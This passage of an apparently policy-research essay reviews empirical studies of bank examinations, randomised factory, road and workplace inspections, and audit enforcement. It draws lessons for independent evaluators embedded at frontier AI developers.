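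If the PCAOB has become more lenient, researchers will eventually be able to repeat the forecast study to see how weaker inspections affect managers' forecasts. Accuracy should fall if the earlier gain depended on auditors' fear of inspectors, but not if companies permanently repaired the systems that produce their figures.

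## Bank examinations: what changed when examiners came more or less often

Bank examiners read a bank's files and question its managers without an auditor in between. Studies of several changes in how often or how closely examiners do this provide fairly convincing evidence that examinations change what banks record and how they lend. It is much less clear whether managers learn anything from them, because managers often know that a loan has gone bad long before the bank admits it.

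### What bank examiners do

Examiners usually take a sample of loans and, for each one, read the borrower's accounts, the payment record and the valuation of any property securing the loan. They grade each loan and compare their grade with the bank's. They also read board minutes, internal audit reports and risk models, and question the staff responsible. In the US, they score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. A profitable bank can get a poor score for management if its executives don't understand the risks they are taking.

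The scores and most of the findings are confidential. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) explains that officials have long sent banks formal letters, called "matters requiring attention", about problems they need to fix urgently. The board has to answer, and examiners check later whether the bank did what it promised. If it didn't, supervisors can issue orders, impose fines and remove executives. Examination is one part of supervision, which also includes reading a bank's regular reports and pressing its managers to fix problems.

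Dario Amodei cited this system as a precedent for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic later argued that large banks understand their own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside them to catch dangerous risk-taking in time. It admitted that the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

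This reasoning assumes that the company already knows what embedded evaluators would find. If it does, the evaluators may inform the public and restrain the company, but its managers won't learn much from them.

The blogger SE Gyges objects, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point limits how far the banking evidence applies to embedded evaluators, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

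### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

In September 1983, a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Of the supervision division's 48 employees, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained, and they split almost 500 thrifts in five states. In later years, a supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

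Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the official reason for moving was Dallas's better transport links, which had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. The rules on lending and capital stayed the same. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Their 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, gives these results:

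| Outcome at the affected thrifts | Change relative to other thrifts |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% more growth |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Core capital, without accounting devices | Down about 1 point |

By the mid-1980s, the average thrift's net worth was only about 3.5% of its assets. If it had held an extra 7% of its assets in risky investments and those had lost half their value, the loss would have wiped out its net worth.

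The two rows on capital matter most for anyone who relies on a company's own reports. Thrifts could count items such as goodwill and deferred losses towards their reported capital, and the affected thrifts did so more than others. An official who read only the reported capital ratio would have thought the affected thrifts had become safer.

Kandrac and Schlusche checked several other explanations. Falling oil prices hurt parts of the district, but thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Texas thrifts had a reputation for recklessness, but they responded no differently from other thrifts in the district. Thrifts with little capital, which had the most reason to gamble, responded no more than healthier ones. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no effect. This last check is the most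 persuasive, but all the affected thrifts were in one district, so some other shock that hit only its thrifts remains possible.

Risky investments stopped growing when staff from the other districts arrived in early 1986. Those districts had promised 250 people for a six-week campaign, during which examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 number. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

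By then the loss of supervision had done a good deal of damage. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that it led to about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. Failing thrifts in the district also stayed open too long. The odds that a failed thrift had fallen below the minimum capital requirement a year before it closed were about three times as high there as elsewhere.

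This experiment measures records and decisions, but it reduced both access to files and the power to press for changes. In the thrift system, examiners checked the books for technical compliance but could not judge what a loan was worth or ask for corrections. Supervisors could assess the loans and the managers, and could press the board to act. The district lost most of its supervisors in the move, while examinations per thrift fell by 28% and often shrank to visits of less than a day. It is therefore hard to say how much of the extra risk came from having fewer people read the files and how much from having fewer people who could object to what was in them.

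Adding inspectors to an industry that has never had them might also have a smaller effect than removing them from an industry that already has them. The thrifts had just gained permission to make new kinds of loans, and depositors had little reason to worry about how the thrifts used that permission because their deposits were insured.

### More hours and more frequent visits

A regulator can usually choose a level of inspection between none and a full team. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied how additional attention affected banks that already had supervisors. Using records of how US Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time, they found that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain.

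Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the five largest banks in a Federal Reserve district receive 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than similarly sized banks outside their district's top five. A bank with $30 billion in assets might, for example, be the third-largest in one district and the twentieth in another. Hirtle and colleagues compared matched banks from the two groups. The banks that received more supervision held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

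According to Kandrac and Schlusche, an early version of the study also found that closely supervised banks kept similar reserves against loan losses to other banks', even though fewer of their borrowers were behind on payments. This means they were more cautious in their accounts as well as in their lending. The study's design is weaker than the Little Rock one because a bank that dominates its region may differ from a similar bank elsewhere in ways that matching can't capture. The study is still relevant to whether six evaluators are enough for a frontier developer, since it suggests that the number of hours matters and not just whether someone is there.

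US law lets small, healthy banks go 18 months between full examinations but requires one every 12 months for banks above a certain size. In *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Rezende and Wu (2014) compared banks just above and just below that size. These banks should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in performance at the threshold is probably due to the examinations. Rezende and Wu found that more frequent examinations made banks more profitable by reducing loan losses and late payments. The comparison could mislead if cautious banks deliberately stayed below the threshold, and it applies only to banks near it.

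Higher profits are hard to explain if examiners only made banks act on what the banks already knew. A profit-seeking manager who knew that a loan would lose money should have refused it without an examiner's encouragement. One possible explanation is that examiners taught managers something. Another is that some managers were paid for growth, or wanted to delay an embarrassing loss until after their next bonus, and the bank's owners couldn't easily see this. In that case, examiners raised profits by doing some of the owners' monitoring, without teaching the managers anything.

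### Surprise inspections of bad loans

Two European studies looked directly at loans that banks had reason to misdescribe. When a bank classifies a loan as non-performing, meaning that the borrower has stopped paying or will probably stop, it usually has to set aside more money and report a lower profit. It can postpone both by lending the borrower enough to keep up the payments.

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) studied unexpected inspections of Italian banks chosen almost at random. Inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing. Passalacqua and colleagues infer that banks tend to misreport losses and keep lending to weak firms unless someone audits them. Lending then fell temporarily. According to the Bank of Italy version of the study, the inspected banks also changed their lending policies, and more of their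 new loans went to productive firms.

The first of these results is about records and the second is about decisions, so together they cover two of the three steps from access to better decisions, more than most studies do. They don't cover the remaining step, which is whether anyone at the bank knew more than before.

*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim and colleagues) studied Portuguese banks' loans to "zombie" firms, which survive only because lenders keep refinancing them. The first of two special inspection programmes, in mid-2012, covered loans to construction and real estate. The second, a year later, covered all sectors. The timing and intrusiveness of both programmes surprised the banks.

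The study used a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to the usual two. Suppose the inspections had these effects on the share of firms that got new loans (the numbers are invented):

| Bank and borrower | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected bank, zombie firms | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Inspected bank, healthy firms | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Other bank, zombie firms | 40% | 36% | −4 points |
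| Other bank, healthy firms | 60% | 58% | −2 points |

Inspected banks cut refinancing by 10 points more for zombies than for healthy firms. Uninspected banks did so by 2 points, which might reflect the recession, so the estimated effect of inspection is the difference, a fall of 8 points. Bonfim and colleagues also compared inspected and uninspected banks that lent to the same firm in the same quarter, and found that inspected banks became less likely to refinance zombies. A sudden change in the firm's own fortunes can't explain this result, so it is evidence about the banks' decisions.

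Supervisors may be able to influence banks without visiting them. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik) examines software that Brazil's central bank uses to search banks' data for early signs of trouble. When supervisors followed up, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers. This is encouraging for using software to search an AI developer's logs, though Brazil's banks report to their central bank in a standard format and AI developers have no equivalent format.

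### Finding a problem or forcing someone to admit it

An examiner might discover that a bank has lent to 40 companies that all depend on the same property developer. Each loan officer knew about a few of the loans, but nobody had added them up, so the examiner has told managers something new. Another examiner might ask why the bank lent a failing hotel the money to pay its interest. Everyone involved already knew why, so the examiner has only made the bank admit it.

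Both loans would appear as reclassified in the data. These signs could help to tell the two cases apart:

| Sign | If managers didn't know | If managers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate before the inspection | Same as on sound loans | Higher, to cover the risk |
| Response to news of an inspection | Little until examiners report | Immediate |
| Behaviour after examiners leave | Improvement lasts | Old habits return |

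The German banks mentioned earlier charged higher interest on loans that their own models rated as safer, so they seem to have known about the risk and left it out of the official estimate.

Evidence on the second and third comes from the European Central Bank's review of bank assets before it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014. In *Stressed Banks*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues found that banks under review reduced lending and sold riskier securities after the announcement, cutting the riskiest most. They bought riskier securities again after the review. The banks almost certainly knew which securities were risky without an examiner's help, since they cut those most. Some may have learned about their loans while preparing for the review, but the return to riskier securities looks much more like they were waiting for it to end.

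The Little Rock episode also fits this interpretation. The staff who arrived in 1986 had no previous knowledge of the thrifts, yet risky investments stopped growing as soon as they came. The thrifts had also used accounting devices to hide their weakness, which suggests that the people running them probably knew about it.

Large euro-area banks, however, set aside more money against commercial property loans after on-site inspections between 2020 and 2024, and the increase persisted. After targeted reviews, which are lighter and reach more banks, the amount rose immediately, but the increase was short-lived. The increase after inspections may have lasted because a long inspection can correct the method a bank uses to estimate losses, and the bank keeps using the better method after the inspectors leave. Banks may also have expected a more thorough follow-up after an inspection.

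On balance, the rival interpretation better explains most of these studies. Banks usually seem to know, at some level, about the problems examiners make them report.

But a chief executive may not know what a loan officer knows. An officer who has kept a struggling hotel in business for two years may have told nobody, so the chief executive finds out only when an examiner forces the officer to reclassify the loan. If this happens in 50 branches, the chief executive may learn for the first time how much money the bank is about to lose. Examinations could have the same effect at an AI developer where engineers know that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack but the people deciding on a release don't.

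Researchers can see a bank loan, its classification and its interest rate, but not the conversation between the loan officer and the branch manager, so they can't tell who knew about a problem before examiners raised it. Researchers studying AI developers could find out more if inspectors were able to read dated messages and test reports, which would show whether a finding had reached senior managers before the inspectors raised it.

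The distinction also affects whom a regulator should hire. If managers mostly lack information, technical experts who can spot a badly designed test are valuable even without legal powers. If managers already know about a problem and are putting off the repair, a less expert official who can refuse to accept a delay may achieve more. Examiners had noticed weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, which suggests that finding problems is not enough on its own.

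### Correcting how a bank is run

*The Death of a Regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, comes closest to showing that supervisors can make a bank better at its job. In 2011 the US government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient agency, and moved the thrifts it oversaw to stricter supervisors. Granja and Leuz compared these thrifts with banks whose supervisor had not changed.

The thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% under stricter supervision, even though making banks admit losses and hold on to capital might have been expected to reduce lending. The increase was concentrated in thrifts with plenty of capital and in those most affected by the change. Granja and Leuz conclude that strict supervisors can correct weaknesses in how a bank is managed and how it assesses loans.

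Better information could explain the increase in small-business lending more easily than forcing banks to admit known losses could, because a bank that can tell good small businesses from bad ones can lend to more of them. This explanation is still inferred from the lending figures. The thrifts were also moving out of mortgages after the financial crisis, which explains part of the increase but, according to Granja and Leuz, not all of it.

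The equivalent for an AI developer would be an inspector who makes the company improve how it tests its models, after which managers trust the results and approve some releases faster. Unlike bank supervisors, the inspector would have no settled standards to use.

### What examinations cost

Banks that lend less after an inspection may be refusing firms that should have failed years ago, but sound borrowers can suffer too. Borrowers in a small town with one troubled bank can't easily go elsewhere. In *The real effects of banking supervision*, Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2016) studied enforcement actions against banks that operate in a single local market. The actions temporarily slowed the growth of local incomes, reduced the number of businesses and raised unemployment.

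Risk can also move to firms that examiners don't inspect. Abbassi and colleagues found that when banks sold risky securities before the European review, financial firms outside the banking system bought them. Asset prices fell, and some companies found it harder to get credit. If a regulator inspected only the largest AI developers, some dangerous work might move to smaller or foreign ones. It is uncertain how much would move, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

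Barr (2025), in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, argues that the benefits of supervision exceed its costs. He cites research in which more closely supervised banks are safer than other banks and just as profitable. As a governor of the Federal Reserve, he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the findings of Hirtle and colleagues support both points. None of these studies adds up all the costs, including the time bank staff spend answering examiners.

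The US government has since been reducing supervision. Reuters reported in September 2025 that three agencies had postponed, narrowed or cancelled some examinations and that supervisors were sending fewer formal letters. Most of the cuts affected subjects such as climate and reputational risk, but examiners had also narrowed some reviews of critical banking issues. Two months later, Barr warned of growing pressure to weaken bank ratings and reduce the number of examiners.

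Researchers will probably try to use these cuts as another natural experiment. The deliberate changes to what examiners look at will be hard to study, because the agencies cut back on subjects they considered unimportant and did so at many banks at once. But layoffs and a hiring freeze forced some of the other cuts. If these left some regional offices much shorter of staff than others, for reasons unrelated to the banks there, comparing banks across offices could come close to repeating the Little Rock natural experiment.

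## Randomised inspections in factories and public works

Some regulators have chosen whom to inspect by lottery, so the inspected and uninspected groups differ at first only by chance. Researchers have used lotteries to study polluting factories in India, village roads in Indonesia and dangerous workplaces in the US. Inspections usually helped, though sometimes only a little. None of the studies measured what managers knew, but a few of their details provide clues about it.

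### Auditors hired by the polluter

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the factories most likely to pollute must send the regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 factories, most of them in textiles.

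About half the factories kept the usual system. The researchers assigned each of the others a randomly chosen auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees (about $1,050) per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

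Audits under the usual system were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, compared with only 19% in the re-checks. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly would typically have cost the auditor around 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

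Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement cut false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Gujarat already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing a factory for more than three years in a row and could revoke their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. This is a bad sign for laws like Illinois's, under which AI developers will hire their own auditors. It also suggests that the FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke verifiers' licences might not be enough unless someone regularly repeats part of the verifiers' work.

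Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. Near the end of the experiment, engineers also re-checked some factories that were still under the usual system. The auditors affected seem to have become more accurate, although their clients still chose and paid them. This second result is tentative, but it suggests that random re-checks might help even where an AI developer insists on choosing its own evaluator.

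About six months after the last audit, factories under the new system also had lower emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

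### Twice as many inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment with the same regulator. The researchers doubled the rate of official inspections at some factories and made the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

The extra visits may have gone to the wrong factories, since they found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When it could choose, the regulator visited half of the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. The researchers estimate that these chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

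The evidence from Gujarat is some of the best for giving AI supervisors discretion. An inspector who divides the week equally among a developer's teams will spend most of it on teams with little to hide. But Gujarat's regulator had inspected factories for years and still had poor information about which ones polluted heavily. A new AI regulator would know even less, and its first guesses about where to look might be little better than choosing at random.

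### Audits of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $9,000 per village. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Officials in 283 of the villages, chosen by lottery, learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to work out how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, which Olken used to estimate what each road should have cost and compare that with the cost the village had reported. He also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is lost during honest construction.

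About 28% of reported spending on the roads was missing in the ordinary villages, compared with 19% in those expecting an audit. The estimated effect ranges from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and Olken settles on about 8. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their audit, so the threat of an audit seems to have reduced the theft, rather than anything the auditors corrected.

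Even when villages were certain to be audited, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as badly kept ledgers and missing receipts, which rarely prove a crime. The findings were still useful because villages with worse paperwork also tended to have more money missing. An inspector of AI developers who finds a test report without transcripts should look harder, without assuming that anyone is hiding something.

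Some of the corruption may have changed form. Officials who expected an audit gave more of the construction jobs to relatives of the people running the project, and the auditors didn't check who was hired. But the officials may simply have trusted relatives to work harder.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance at public meetings about the project by roughly 40%, but had little effect on the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms reduced that amount only when schools handed them out, which stopped village officials from steering the forms to their supporters. OpenAI controls the list of employees whom Apollo Research may interview, which could weaken Apollo's review in the same way.

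### Safety inspections at American workplaces

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Relative to the comparison firms, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported signs that the improvement lasted at least five years.

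The study's design was weaker than a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation, although Levine described it as one. The researchers did not have the list from which the state had drawn the firms, so they could not identify those that had lost the lottery. They matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor, in its review of the study, therefore classes the design as non-experimental and rates the causal evidence as moderate. The result is still fairly convincing because the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

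A federal programme provides a cleaner test. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel explain in an online appendix to their later study that when a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software selected some at random, and that workplaces learned they were on the list only when an inspector arrived.

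Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The workplaces that OSHA's lottery picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year of the draw and the next three years. Inspectors reached about 80% of them, so the estimated reduction at inspected workplaces is about 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

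In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger effect of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The difference may partly reflect later inspections of the comparison group. Within three years, OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes the 4% figure too low. But the smaller estimates followed a plan that the researchers had registered in advance, which left them less room to choose a favourable method.

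They also find that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have been nearly as effective. As in Gujarat, random inspections are useful for measuring an effect but use inspectors inefficiently.

Studies that rely less on random selection tend to find larger effects. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a plausible range from 3% to 43%. Inspections may not have caused all of this reduction, because inspectors often visit after a serious accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

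Inspections can also change how many injuries employers report without changing how many occur. According to Levine, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The California study avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims, since inspections give firms no new reason to record those differently. The federal study had to use employers' own reports, so the researchers concentrated on serious injuries, which are harder to leave out.

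Researchers studying AI developers could similarly check incident reports against automatic software logs, which depend less on whether an engineer chooses to report a problem.

### Did managers learn anything?

The Indonesian officials probably learned very little from the audits, since anyone stealing from a road project already knew about it. Olken also measured aspects of quality that depend more on skill than on money, such as how compact the road was and the shape of the rocks, and found no improvement. The audits seem to have reduced theft without improving the officials' building skills.

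It is harder to tell why Gujarat's factories cut their pollution. If an auditor had invented the readings, a factory's managers might not have known how much they polluted until they had an honest audit. But the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution, so this knowledge alone gave the managers little reason to spend money on reducing it. The dirtiest factories improved most, which suggests that they acted more from fear of the regulator than because of new information.

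Workplace safety provides the best case that inspections work by teaching managers, because employers already pay for many of the injuries. Levine estimates that each Californian inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, and finds no sign of lost jobs or sales. These savings are hard to explain if managers already knew what to fix, as are the higher earnings of banks when examiners came more often. OSHA's inspectors also do some teaching. They walk through the workplace looking for hazards, then discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the safety system with management.

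The findings call for caution, partly because the savings depend heavily on executives' guesses about indirect costs such as lost production. The study also could not rule out a fall in sales of about 8%, so the improvements may have cost more than they appeared. Managers may also have known about a hazard but not got round to fixing it.

If this interpretation is right, inspectors can most easily improve decisions by telling managers about problems that hurt the company itself. At an AI developer, these would be ordinary errors that drive customers away, more than catastrophic risks that would mostly harm other people.

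### Running a lottery inside AI companies

A lottery among the developers themselves would be almost useless. If a regulator inspected two of five developers, there would be only ten possible pairs to draw. Even if the two inspected companies ended up with the best records, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten.

The random selection would have to happen inside the companies. An evaluator could copy the Gujarat re-checks by waiting until test reports were final, drawing 20% of them at random, reading the full transcripts and repeating some of the tests. This would give a fair estimate of how many reports were misleading, and neither the company nor the evaluator could steer the selection. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably try this now, but they should still spend most of their time following up whatever looks suspicious, because targeted inspections did much better than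 random ones in Gujarat.

To test whether the threat of a re-check improves reports, the evaluator could tell half the testing teams that each report has a 50% chance of a re-check and the other half that the chance is 5%. Re-checking 20% of all reports would not answer this question, because every report would face the same threat. The evaluator should randomise by team rather than by report, since an engineer who learns to take better notes will probably do so for every report. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because he worried about a similar spillover between neighbouring villages.

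Even then, the sample would be small. Suppose five developers have 20 testing teams each, and 80% of the closely watched teams keep complete files compared with 60% of the others. With 50 teams in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 18 points. The study would only just detect an effect that large and would probably miss an effect of 10 points.

Randomly selecting periods instead of teams for review would provide more comparisons, but staff who knew that March was a review month could postpone an awkward test until April. Selecting the months afterwards would prevent this, but staff would then face the same chance of review every month, so comparing months would no longer measure the effect of that threat.

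A different lottery could separate the effect of learning from the effect of fear. Inspectors would examine every monitoring system, so that all the teams faced the same threat, but managers would receive the findings for a random half of the systems immediately and for the rest a month later. During that month, managers would predict how many staged attacks each system would catch. If they predicted better for the systems whose findings they had received, the findings must have taught them something. Inspectors would have to report urgent findings immediately for both halves, which would make the measured effect smaller, because managers would probably learn most from those findings.

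## Does the effect depend on enforcement? Strong and weak regimes compared

Only one result connects enforcement directly to what managers know. In 2020, Christensen and colleagues reported that after the PCAOB gained access to foreign auditors, managers' forecasts improved more in countries with stronger legal institutions. They took this as a sign that good institutions help new regulation work. The abstract of the version a journal accepted in 2022 no longer mentions this finding.

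They may just have needed the space, since by then they were mainly arguing that managers had better internal information. But in 2019 the abstract had featured another comparison, between companies whose discretionary accruals fell a lot and those whose accruals fell a little. Researchers who try several comparisons will sometimes find a pattern by luck. If someone divides a sample in five unrelated ways and none of the divisions matters, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

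The small number of countries is probably a bigger problem. Inspectors gained access one country at a time, and many of the agreements were with prosperous European states, so the comparison includes only a few countries with weaker institutions. Anything else unusual about those few, such as an unstable currency, could explain why forecasts there improved less.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the inspector's own power, because the PCAOB can punish any auditor on its register, wherever the auditor works. Countries differ in their local systems of courts, prosecutors and shareholders who can sue. If the result is right, American inspections work better where the local system is strong.

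Other studies disagree even on this. Song (2012), in *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*, found the benefits of inspection concentrated in common-law countries, which tend to protect investors well. Shroff found larger effects on investment where the local audit regulator did not inspect or did not exist. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure* reports a weaker link between heavier auditing and management forecasts where investors have more protection, though it measured how often managers issued forecasts, not how accurate they were. These findings could all be true if good courts help an inspector while a good local inspector makes a foreign one redundant. The 2020 result is a reason to look harder at enforcement, but it is weak evidence by itself.

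### The same rules under different enforcement

In 2005 the European Union began requiring listed companies to use the same accounting rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards. Only some countries also changed how they enforced those rules. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used this difference to test whether the new rules or the changes in enforcement mattered. They surveyed securities regulators, accountants and academics to establish when each of 56 countries had made substantial changes to enforcement between 2001 and 2009.

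They measured liquidity, which is how cheaply investors can trade a share. If a dealer sells a share at €10.05 and buys it back at €9.95, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses about 1%. Dealers usually narrow this gap when they worry less that the other trader knows something left out of the accounts.

Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in the five countries that made the standards mandatory and strengthened enforcement at the same time: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. It barely changed elsewhere, even in countries with strong legal systems. Companies that had already adopted the standards voluntarily help separate the two effects, because the new requirement changed little about their accounting. Their liquidity also rose, but only in countries that had strengthened enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement without adopting the standards and saw a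 similar rise in liquidity.

This is fairly convincing evidence that new rules achieve little without enforcement. It also undermines the 2020 forecast result, because Christensen, Hail and Leuz got different answers when they divided countries by the quality of their institutions and when they divided them by changes in enforcement. They suggest revisiting earlier findings that relied on institutional quality.

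"Enforcement" here includes new supervisory agencies and proactive reviews, in which officials read companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. These are closer to inspection than to punishment, so the study can't show whether officials needed penalties as well as access. Other reforms, such as changes to audit regulation, may have happened at the same time. Investors could also have become more confident without a company's managers learning anything.

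In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2014) also examined two European directives, one against market abuse such as insider trading and one on transparency. They found larger gains in liquidity where countries implemented the directives more strictly and where securities regulation had traditionally been tougher. Countries that started with weaker regulation did not catch up, so adopting the same rules made the countries' markets less alike.

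Creating an oversight body does not guarantee better audits either. Amsterdam Business School (2026) describes two decades of cross-country data on public audit regulators. It reports some evidence that introducing a regulator improves audits, especially if the regulator has certain design features, but the result depends on the measure of quality and the method used.

Researchers will struggle to repeat these comparisons for AI. German and Italian manufacturers can follow the same accounting rules under different enforcers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both regulated by California and the EU, and soon will be by New York. No group of similar developers faces only the weaker regime.

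Enforcement might matter at three points: giving inspectors access, keeping records truthful, and making managers act on what inspectors find. The European studies mix these effects together, while a few other cases separate them better.

### How inspectors got into China

By 2020, more than 200 Chinese companies were listed on American exchanges, and the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors. Chinese officials argued that audit papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections would infringe China's sovereignty. American law required the auditors to hand over papers that Chinese law required them to withhold.

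American regulators tried persuasion and modest penalties first. In 2013 the PCAOB signed an agreement with Chinese authorities on sharing documents for investigations, but later complained that it received too little. The SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four for withholding audit papers. In 2015 each paid $500,000 to settle, a trivial amount for firms of their size, and inspectors still had no access for another seven years.

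Chen and Conaway (2022), in *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, studied American multinationals whose foreign operations probably had local auditors. When news came out between 2010 and 2018 that a country had denied access to the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, companies with large operations there lost an average of 0.43% of their market value, or about $45 million each. When a country later let inspectors in, such companies gained 0.72%, or about $75 million.

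These price changes suggest that access is valuable, but they put little pressure on the foreign governments that refused it, because the shareholders of American companies bore the cost.

Congress changed this after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted in April 2020 that employees had invented roughly $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The penalty now fell on companies that wanted American capital, and indirectly on the Chinese government, which wanted those companies to be able to raise it.

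| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The delisting law takes effect |
| December 2021 | The PCAOB formally declares that it cannot inspect fully in mainland China or Hong Kong |
| August 2022 | Chinese authorities sign an agreement on inspections |
| September to November 2022 | More than 30 PCAOB staff inspect two firms in Hong Kong |
| December 2022 | The PCAOB announces that it has secured complete access, and Congress shortens the deadline to two years |
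| May 2023 | The PCAOB publishes its first reports, with serious deficiencies in seven of eight audits |

The 2022 agreement let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, read complete audit papers and interview staff. It came after a decade of refusals and less than two years after the threat of delisting. There is no comparison group, and Chinese officials may also have wanted to calm investors during a bad year for the economy. Still, the timing suggests that the threat very probably contributed.

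Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, but a government worried about state secrets would have been especially concerned about their files. Enforcement may therefore have opened some companies' files partly by driving away the companies with the most sensitive ones. A frontier developer could similarly keep a model out of a market whose regulator demands more access than the developer wants to give.

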